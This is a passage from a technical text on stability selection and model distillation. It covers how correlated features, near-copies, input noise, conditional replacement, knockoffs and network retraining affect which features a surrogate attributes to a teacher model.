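Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method with the same design. They simulated 200 rows and 200 features. The first two features were relevant, and the third had a correlation of ρ with each. For ρ above 0.5, the ordinary lasso always included the third feature. With α = 0.5 or 0.2, the randomised lasso still selected the two relevant features with probability close to 1 and selected the third much less often.

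They also proved a theorem for linear models with normally distributed noise. If no small group of features is too close to collinear, then for some threshold below 1 the method very probably selects no null feature at any penalty above a certain minimum, and finds every relevant feature whose coefficient is large enough. The result is strong because it does not need the irrepresentable condition. However, the theorem does not give the threshold, which may be very close to 1, and it assumes at least seven relevant features, so it does not strictly cover their own illustration. Values of α between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well in practice. A lower α excludes null features more often but also makes the reweighted columns closer to collinear.

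### Near-copies split the vote

Correlation can also cause the opposite error. Near-copies of an input are selected in place of one another, as neighbouring cut points in a tree are, so all of them may fall short of a selection-frequency threshold above ½.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof that this happens with the lasso. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and a slightly weaker feature. The analyst observes the weaker feature and two equally good near-copies of the hidden variable. As the sample grows, the lasso's first pick is one of the two copies, each with probability approaching ½, and its second is the weaker feature. The weaker feature's selection frequency therefore tends to 1, while each copy's tends to ½. The theorem covers only a narrow case, in which the copies become more alike as the sample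 grows and the hidden variable's advantage is small.

With a teacher to query, it matters how the teacher uses the copies. If it uses only one of them, that one predicts slightly better and wins once there are enough queries. If it uses both equally, a one-feature surrogate or the first split of a tree will go on choosing each of them half the time. (A lasso with room to spare eventually selects both.)

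Faletto and Bien simulated 200 rows with 100 features. Ten features were near-copies of a hidden variable, each with a correlation of 0.9 to it, ten had smaller effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Ordinary stability selection ranked many of the weaker features above the copies and, at most model sizes, predicted worse than a single lasso. It was also the most stable method at most sizes, because it tended to ignore the copies while the other methods chose among them at random.

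Their solution is to select clusters of features. A cluster's selection frequency is the share of subsamples on which the base selector picks at least one of its members, an idea that Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned briefly. If the analyst fixes the clusters in advance, Shah and Samworth's bounds apply to them unchanged. The surrogate uses a weighted average of each selected cluster's members. In the simulation, the cluster version predicted better than ordinary stability selection.

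Faletto and Bien also predicted the flowering time of 1,058 lines of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* from 1,000 genetic markers. They grouped the markers by correlation and repeated the analysis on 100 random divisions of the data. Weighting the members of each cluster by selection frequency gave the most accurate model. The versions that average cluster members were also the most stable at the model sizes that predicted best.

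In distillation, the analyst can form the clusters from a large set of unlabelled inputs, just as they can compute the quantiles for cut points. In the X3 example, joining any two inputs with a correlation above 0.5 puts X1, X2 and X3 in one cluster. This cluster's selection frequency is close to 1, so the analyst correctly concludes that the teacher uses at least one of the three inputs, but still doesn't know which.

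### Adding noise to the inputs

Nouraie and colleagues tried to exclude features that are selected only because they correlate with relevant ones. Their method, 2D stability selection, adds random noise to the features before each fit and repeats this at several noise levels. It then ranks the features by their average selection frequency across the levels and keeps those above the largest gap between consecutive averages.

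The noise works like an additional penalty. If every feature receives independent noise with variance ν², the expected squared error of a linear model rises by ν² Σⱼ βⱼ². A penalty on squared coefficients is called a ridge penalty, and a lasso with a ridge penalty is an elastic net. For uncorrelated relevant features, the sum in the irrepresentable condition becomes

(A + ν²B/c) / (1 + ν²)

Here A is the original sum and B is the null feature's covariance with the output. The new value is a weighted average of A and B/c. Noise can therefore bring the sum below 1 only if the null feature's overall correlation with the output is weak or in the opposite direction.

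In their main design, the null feature's correlations with five relevant features almost cancel in the output, so that A = 1.125 and B = −0.1. They hid these features among 1,000 and ran each setting 200 times. The elastic net in the table is ordinary stability selection with a fixed ridge penalty and no noise:

| Correlated null features | Rows | Any of them kept: ordinary | 2D | Elastic net | All selections right: ordinary | 2D | Elastic net |
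|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 21.0% | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 400 | 73.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 200 | 76.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 400 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 78.0% |

With one correlated null feature and 100 rows, ordinary stability selection kept that feature just 16.5% of the time, so the error became more common with more data. Both alternatives nearly eliminated it. The elastic net was right more often than the noisy version in every case, and Nouraie and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the ridge effect rather than the randomness. They also give a design in which the relevant features correlate with each other and noise makes selection worse. As the sample grew, the best success rate with noise fell from 32% to almost zero, while the plain lasso stayed between 34% and 45%.

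Neither version would remove X3. In that example, A and B are both 1.2, and c must be below 1.2 for the lasso to select anything, so the weighted average is above 1 at every noise level. Adding equal noise to every column reduces all the correlations with the output by the same proportion, so X3 still has the highest correlation.

With a teacher, the noise can also be added before querying instead of afterwards. The pseudo-labels then belong to the noisy inputs, and the noise weakens the link between X3 and the inputs it is correlated with. With a noise variance of 0.25, the R² of X3 alone falls from 0.72 to 0.46, while that of X1 stays at 0.50. The irrepresentable sum falls to 0.96, and any noise variance above 0.2 brings it below 1. The samplers that Zhou and colleagues used already add noise before querying, but for a different reason. However, adding noise this way moves the queries further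 from realistic combinations of inputs.

### A selection frequency of 1 does not make a feature necessary

An item can also recur because of how the software breaks ties. Suppose the inputs include a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. After rescaling, the two columns are identical, so they tie on every subsample. Many programs break ties by taking the first column. If Celsius comes first, it has a selection frequency of 1. Swapping the columns swaps their frequencies, even though a surrogate that uses either column is equally faithful.

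Shuffling the columns before each fit reveals this, since both frequencies drop to about ½. It does not reveal the problem with X3, which is selected because it gives the best fit. A more general check is to forbid the item, refit the surrogate and measure how much fidelity falls. Forbidding the Celsius column does not reduce fidelity. Forbidding X3 lowers the R² of a one-feature surrogate from 0.72 to 0.50, but does not lower that of the best two-feature surrogate. An item can thus be necessary at one surrogate size and unnecessary at the next, and neither result determines whether the teacher uses it.

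### Changing one input at a time

Anyone who can query the teacher can test whether it uses an input without relying on a surrogate, by changing that input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes. The output never changes when X3 is changed, but it does after a single change to X1. This comparison is usually impossible with measured data, because nobody can observe the same patient with a different age.

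The test also finds inputs that a linear surrogate misses. In the earlier example of a teacher that outputs 1 only when x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, x₁ has no linear correlation with the output. But replacing x₁ by a fresh draw changes the output 18% of the time, so 50 replacements would almost certainly show that the output depends on x₁.

A single change in the output larger than rounding error proves that the teacher uses the input. Seeing no change is evidence that it does not, and more replacements make that evidence stronger. If a share r of random replacements changes the output, the chance of seeing no change in m replacements is (1 − r)^m. After 10,000 replacements without a change, r is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

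Most networks give every input at least a little weight, so the size of the effect is usually more informative. Let D be the absolute change in an output that lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and let D̄ be its average over m independent replacements. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent quantities in that range, gives an upper limit on the true average effect with confidence 1 − δ:

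average effect ≤ D̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. To cover 100 inputs at once, the analyst replaces δ with δ/100, which raises the margin to only 0.020. Subtracting the same margin from D̄ gives a lower limit. Neither limit requires exchangeability or any assumption about the form of the teacher.

The method also works for splits and rules. To test a split, the analyst moves the feature's value across the cut point. To test a rule, the analyst takes inputs that satisfy the whole rule and breaks one condition at a time. Testing every feature this way takes little compute, but testing a million candidate rules takes a lot, so stability selection is still useful for shortlisting candidates.

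Changing one input at a time can miss the influence of redundant inputs. Suppose a teacher receives three readings of the same temperature and raises an alarm when at least two are high. If the three always agree, changing one of them never affects the alarm, so all three would appear irrelevant. Changing all three together avoids this problem, which is another reason to identify clusters first.

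### The objection from implausible inputs

Replacing one input while holding the others fixed can create cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing pregnancy status this way in a model that also includes gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men. The teacher's training data contains no such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

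One study simulated an outcome that depended linearly on nine of ten features, trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows, and measured how much shuffling each feature worsened the predictions. The ranking of features by this measure was correct when the features were independent. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked them above three others with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient.

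In a simpler case, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁. The predictions of a forest trained on these data depended almost entirely on x₁ in regions with data, but on both features in regions without data. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into the regions without data, which made x₂ seem important.

This result describes the function correctly, because the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty regions. It is wrong about the process that generated the data, and probably also about what the forest relies on for realistic cases. Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives, including removing features and retraining, conditional permutation, and distillation. However, retraining produces a different teacher, and distillation brings back the problem of X3.

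That leaves conditional replacement, in which the analyst draws the new value from the distribution of that input given all the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, compare the two kinds of replacement using the index

½ × E[(F(x′) − F(x))²]

where x′ is x with one input replaced. This is half the average increase in squared error from shuffling the input, provided the model predicts its target perfectly. In distillation that proviso holds automatically, since the target is the teacher's own output. For the running example, the results are:

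| Input | R² alone | Selection frequency | Index, free replacement | Index, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50 | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| X2 | 0.50 | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| X3 | 0.72 | near 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions correctly give X3 an index of zero. X2 and X3 together partly determine X1, so conditional replacement changes X1 less and lowers its index.

With free replacement, an index of zero means that the model ignores the input, as long as every combination of values can occur. With conditional replacement, the index can also be zero because the other inputs fix the input's value, as with the two temperature columns. With either method, a positive index proves that the model uses the input, since only that input changed. Conditional replacement can therefore confirm that a teacher uses an input on realistic cases, but it can't rule this out.

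An analyst who wrote the sampler often knows the conditional distribution. For instance, given X1 and X2, X3 is 0.6(X1 + X2) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.53. If the inputs come from real data, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest converting each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, predicting it from the others, shuffling the prediction errors across rows, and converting back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal on the converted scale. Without the conversion, some of the new points in their example fell outside the possible range.

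### Knockoffs and tests on a fixed model

Knockoffs build a similar comparison into feature selection. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) generate an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no connection to the outcome once the originals are known. The method keeps only features that predict clearly better than their own copies. It controls the false discovery rate whatever the relationship between features and outcome, provided the rows are independent and the distribution of the features is known. Knowing that distribution is often hard, but Candès and colleagues note that the requirement is met when researchers control the inputs, as in studies of climate models.

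X3 has no advantage over its knockoff, which has the same correlation of 0.6 with X1 and X2. The knockoff therefore predicts the output just as well, and X3 beats it only half the time. The shuffled decoys described earlier don't keep this correlation.

The usual selection rule does not suit very sparse surrogates, however. For a target rate of 10%, the number of copies that clearly beat their originals, plus one, must be at most a tenth of the number of features selected. The method therefore selects either no features or at least ten, and the example has only two to find.

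Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, raise a more basic problem with knockoffs, which test whether the output depends on a feature at all, given the others. In a densely connected network it always does, so rejecting the null hypothesis of no dependence is uninformative. Burns et al. instead test whether the output for a particular input is surprisingly large compared with the outputs after replacing a feature with plausible alternatives.

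Their first test draws K replacements for a feature and computes

p = (1 + number of replacements with an output at least as large) / (K + 1)

It then applies a standard correction for testing many features. A faster version draws one replacement per feature and uses the knockoff rule to choose the cut-off. "Important" has a narrower meaning here than "used", because a feature the network relies on heavily will fail the test if its value in this case is unremarkable.

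Two tests were used to explain a two-layer network with correlated inputs, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The first test found 72% of the important features with a false discovery rate of 13%, and the faster test found 61% with a rate of 14%. On a second model, which responded only when both features in a pair exceeded a cut-off, the tests found 0% and 2.5% of the important features, respectively. This was probably because the correlated features were often so large that their replacements also exceeded the cut-off, leaving the output unchanged.

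Burns and colleagues also compared the faster test with LIME on a photograph of two impala. LIME marked only the animal on the left as important. Replacing that animal with generated background barely changed the network's confidence in "impala", but replacing the one on the right lowered it sharply.

The test is reliable only when the replacements are realistic. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. The test also selected a patch of empty sky, because the image generator had filled it with something unrealistic and the probability fell to 0.811.

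## Variation from retraining the network

The bounds so far treat the teacher as fixed. That suits a question about one deployed network, but people often want to make broader claims, for example that patient records link blood pressure to sepsis, or that a training method tends to produce networks that rely on blood pressure. These claims cover networks that nobody has trained yet. Subsampling the queries to a single teacher cannot test them, because the same network labels every subsample.

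### Two halves with the same teacher

Let π_k(f) be the selection probability of item k when the teacher is f. For a given f, the two halves of a complementary pair are independent, so the base selector picks k on both with probability π_k(f)². Averaged over all the networks that training could have produced, this is

E[π_k(f)²] = (E[π_k(f)])² + Var(π_k(f))

The two-halves proof accounts only for the first term, the square of the average selection probability. The second term is the variance of the selection probability across networks, which is positive unless every network gives the same probability. If k is selected on the first half, the teacher is more likely to be a network that relies on k, so k is also more likely to be selected on the second half.

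Suppose that 5% of trained networks rely on an item and their surrogates always select it, while surrogates of the other 95% never do. Stability selection then keeps the item whenever the analyst's network is one of the 5%, so the chance of keeping it is 0.05. This is sixteen times the bound obtained by treating the halves as independent, which is 0.05²/0.8, or about 0.003, for an average selection probability of 0.05 and τ = 0.9. A higher threshold would not help, because the selection frequency is always 0 or 1.

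If there are 1,000 such items and a network relies on each independently, its surrogate contains about 50 of them. Stability selection keeps all 50, and the nominal bound is 3.1. A second network's surrogate would share only two or three of those 50. Shah and Samworth's theorem still holds for the first network, for which all 50 items have a selection probability of 1.

More queries increase the variance between networks, because they push π_k(f) towards 0 or 1 for each one.

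An analyst with several networks can estimate Var(π_k(f)) by comparing pairs of halves. The variance is the rate at which two halves labelled by the same network both contain the item, minus the rate for two halves labelled by different networks. In the example, these rates are 5% and 0.25%.

### How much trained networks differ

Training involves random initial weights, a random order of examples and often dropout. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these one at a time, training 100 networks for each setting. When two networks predicted the same class for an input, they compared the features that contributed most to each prediction. Changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap in these features on three tabular datasets. The three sources of randomness differed less on two image datasets.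 An analyst who retrains from the same initial weights and only reshuffles the data will therefore probably underestimate the variation.

How much explanations vary between retrained networks also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and measured how well each copy's word scores correlated with the average of the others. When every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the class, the correlation was close to 1. When the second class was any sentence without "John", the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, presumably because no single word identified it. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so networks trained from scratch may differ more.

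Results from other studies vary just as widely. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), training one vision model with three seeds produced three patterns of explanation: aligned, inverted and unexplainable. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) reports similar explanations across three seeds for two models of immune receptors. Three seeds are too few to estimate the variation precisely in either case.

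Coarser descriptions usually recur more often when a network is retrained. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, with four seeds for each of six designs. Networks of the same design agreed on the most influential customer about half the time, and on the most influential type of constraint, such as capacity or time windows, 63% to 99% of the time. The higher figures partly reflect chance, because random guesses among four types of constraint would agree at least a quarter of the time, compared with about 2% for customers.

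Some of the difference between two explanations does not come from retraining the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) refitted sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as combinations of learned features. When only the autoencoder's seed changed, 92% of features had a match with a dictionary size of 512, but only 55% did with a dictionary size of 32,768.

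SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one seed for training and another for the explanation, to separate disagreement caused by retraining from disagreement caused by resampling within SHAP. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with 392 and 988 rows, and resampling caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 rows. Distillation can use the same design, with one seed for the teacher network and another for the queries. Extra queries reduce only the variation from query sampling, and retraining is likely to matter most when the training set is small.

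Changing the type of teacher can have a larger effect than changing its seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings across 24 datasets for models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5, and most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Some of the disagreement probably arises because two models can predict the same class but give it different scores. Still, a claim about the data should hold across model types as well as seeds.

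Most of these studies compare importance scores, not the items in a surrogate. They suggest that Var(π_k(f)) is often too large to ignore, but they do not measure it.

### Retraining for every subsample

The remedy is to resample the original data and retrain:

1. Split the original training data at random into two disjoint halves.
2. Train a network on each half, with its own random seed.
3. Query each network at fresh inputs and run the base selector on the pseudo-labels.
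4. Repeat for about 50 splits, and record the share of surrogates that contain each item.

Training and distillation together now act as the base selector. Shah and Samworth's theorem allows any base selector, so it applies here if the original rows are independent draws. The two networks share neither data nor a seed, so their surrogates are independent, unlike surrogates distilled from a shared teacher. In the 5% example, both surrogates contain the item with probability 0.0025, and the bound of 0.003 is valid. If the sampler perturbs original rows, each network needs a sampler built only from its own half to keep the surrogates independent.

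Fifty splits require training 100 networks, which takes about as much compute as 50 full trainings if training time is proportional to the number of rows. This is rarely practical for a large network. The selection probabilities also describe networks trained on half the data, which may be less accurate than the deployed network and rely on different features. An item that appears in 90% of the surrogates may still be missing from the surrogate of the deployed network.

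Keeping the full dataset and changing only the seed takes less computation. The networks are then independent given that dataset, and even a few are informative. With five retrained networks, an item that 5% of networks rely on has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in three or more surrogates. If an item appears in all five, the analyst can be 95% confident that more than 55% of networks would produce it. If it appears in 20 out of 20, this lower bound rises to 86%.

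Stability across retrained networks supports a claim about the training method on one dataset. Every network can still learn the same chance pattern in the data, whatever its seed. Zhou and colleagues, in their 2022 work on reproducible distillation, described the teacher's uncertainty as irreducible without more training data. That is true of the uncertainty that comes from the data, but averaging several networks into one teacher would reduce the part that comes from the seed.

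Some of the variation comes from the data. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on three different splits of a cancer dataset. All three runs classified the test cases perfectly, but the three most important genes differed between runs.

They also simulated 600 rows with 1,000 features, of which 10 were relevant, and refitted boosted trees to resampled data. Their score is higher for features that are often active, have large effects and vary little between refits. Eight relevant features ranked in the top 12 with either 1,000 refits or ten, but only four did with a single fit, which gave the strongest feature zero importance. The single fit used ordinary SHAP values, so some of the improvement may come from the new score rather than from refitting. The method has no bound on false selections.

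### Causal stability selection

Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi's causal stability selection refits a model of the treatment effect for each subsample. It trains the model on the rows outside the subsample, uses it to label the rows inside, and runs the base selector on those labels.

In the earlier experiment, where other selection methods made too many false selections, the fitted models labelled every row once, so all the subsamples had the errors of the same few models, as they do with a shared teacher. Refitting seems to solve most of this problem. In the main comparisons, causal stability selection kept the false discovery rate at or below its target in both linear and nonlinear settings. In the linear setting, at a target of 10%, it found about 85% of the relevant features, while integrated path stability selection on labels computed once levelled off at a false discovery rate near 50%.

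The two methods also used different effect estimators, so the comparison does not show the effect of refitting alone. But when Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi tried three estimators within causal stability selection, the choice made almost no difference in the linear setting, so refitting is the more likely explanation. The fitted models were ridge regressions and boosted trees, and no experiment used a neural network.

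They prove two bounds on the expected number of false selections. The first has the same form as the bound for integrated path stability selection and needs the same condition on repeated selection of null features, but only on average over the penalties. This condition applies to the estimated labels, so it must hold despite any errors that the fitted models share.

The second bound makes that assumption only for the true labels and adds a term for estimation error. With their usual scoring function, the added term is

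ρ = (6p/ε) × (2Cr + √(1/(4B) + 2m²/n + 4Cr))

Here p is the number of features, B the number of pairs of subsamples, m the size of each subsample and n the total number of rows. r is the root mean squared error of the fitted function, and C measures how sensitive the selector is to errors in the labels. ε is the smallest gap between any feature's score and the threshold. The term goes to zero as B and n grow, provided that r and m²/n also go to zero and ε does not.

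However, this bound gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes. The largest sample in the experiments had n = 32,000 and m = 250, which makes 2m²/n about 3.9. Since ε cannot exceed 1, ρ is at least 11.9p, but no method can make more than p false selections. With 100 features and the same m, ρ could fall below 1 only with more than 45 billion rows, even if the fitted function were perfect. The simulation results are much more encouraging, since the selected features came steadily closer to those chosen with the true labels as n increased.

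The method is well suited to a fitted teacher when the claim is about an unknown relationship in the data that the network estimates, because r is then the network's distance from that relationship. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi also suggest using it to find which features a fitted black-box model depends on. The method seems poorly suited to a question about one network, because that network's pseudo-labels have no estimation error and refitting would replace it with other networks.

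The two selections are not independent in this design either. Each uses inputs from one half of the data and a model trained on the other half, so both depend on all the data. The dependence may be weak if the trained model affects the selection much more than the sampled inputs do. Distillation can avoid the dependence by training a separate network on each half and using the sampler to generate new inputs for each network.

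### A stopping rule for random forests

If the teacher is a random forest, an analyst can estimate the effect of the training data without retraining. The forest averages many trees, each grown on a random subsample of the rows. In large samples this average is approximately normal, and the existing trees are enough to estimate its variance. The estimate depends on how much a tree's prediction changes when its subsample includes a particular row.

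Zhou and colleagues used this result in their 2018 work on approximation trees to decide when a surrogate should stop splitting. At each node, they drew ten inputs and tested whether the forest's predictions for them differed by more than sampling error. They repeated this with ten sets of inputs and averaged the p-values. A high average means that another split would probably describe noise in the forest's training data.

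To check the rule, they simulated 500 datasets of 1,000 rows each. The outcome averaged −1 when the first feature was below 0.5 and +1 when it was above, with a noise standard deviation of 1. A second feature was irrelevant, so the correct tree has one split. At the 5% level, the rule allowed a split at the root in all but 3 datasets and no further splits in any. A test with an exact error rate of 5% would have allowed about 50 of the roughly 1,000 child nodes to split, so the rule is conservative, partly because it averages p-values.

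On the depression questionnaire and a dataset on reoffending, the surrogate reached its maximum depth before the p-values became large, so the forests had more real structure than a shallow tree could show.

The rule detects whether a node has anything left to explain. Two features could explain a real difference almost equally well, and the rule does not test whether a forest trained on other data would lead to the same split. Zhou and colleagues left that question for future work.

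Zhou and colleagues also said that they knew of few similar results for other teachers. The argument for forests does not apply to a single neural network, because the network is not an average of many fits to random subsamples. Its predictions also depend on the seed, and that variation cannot be estimated from one trained network because it contains no repeated fits. An average of many networks, each trained on a random subsample, would have the right form. But Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 trees per forest to get a stable variance estimate, and training nearly that many networks would usually take more computation than the retraining it was meant to avoid.

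### Fitting the data directly

If the claim is about the data, the analyst may not need a teacher. The analyst can run stability selection on the original outcomes, which avoids the network's errors and having to retrain it. A teacher may still help if it smooths out noise. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) distilled several teachers into trees that divide patients into subgroups, and chose the teacher whose subgroups were most stable. In simulations, teachers with more stable subgroups also tended to estimate each subgroup's treatment effect more accurately.

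Fitting one model to each resampled dataset can miss other models that fit equally well. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues therefore find every sparse decision tree whose loss is close to the best on each bootstrap sample. For each feature, they calculate the share of each sample's trees in which the feature's importance is at most a given value, then average the shares across samples. This gives a distribution of importance for each feature, with every bootstrap sample counting equally, however many good trees it has.

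Both steps matter. Across 500 bootstrap samples of a dataset with 124 rows, the number of good trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. On one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 among the good trees, which suggests that a tree can be accurate without it. On another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that the feature is necessary for accuracy.

Donnelly and colleagues connect this distribution to the process that generated the data by assuming that if the good models are close to the true process in loss, they are also close to it in feature importance. This assumption is doubtful when some features are near-copies of others. With the duplicate temperature columns described earlier, a tree can use the wrong column without any increase in loss.

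Listing every good model is feasible for sparse trees but not for neural networks. Retraining produces only the networks that a particular training method tends to find, so it can more easily support a claim about that method than a claim about every network that fits the data well.
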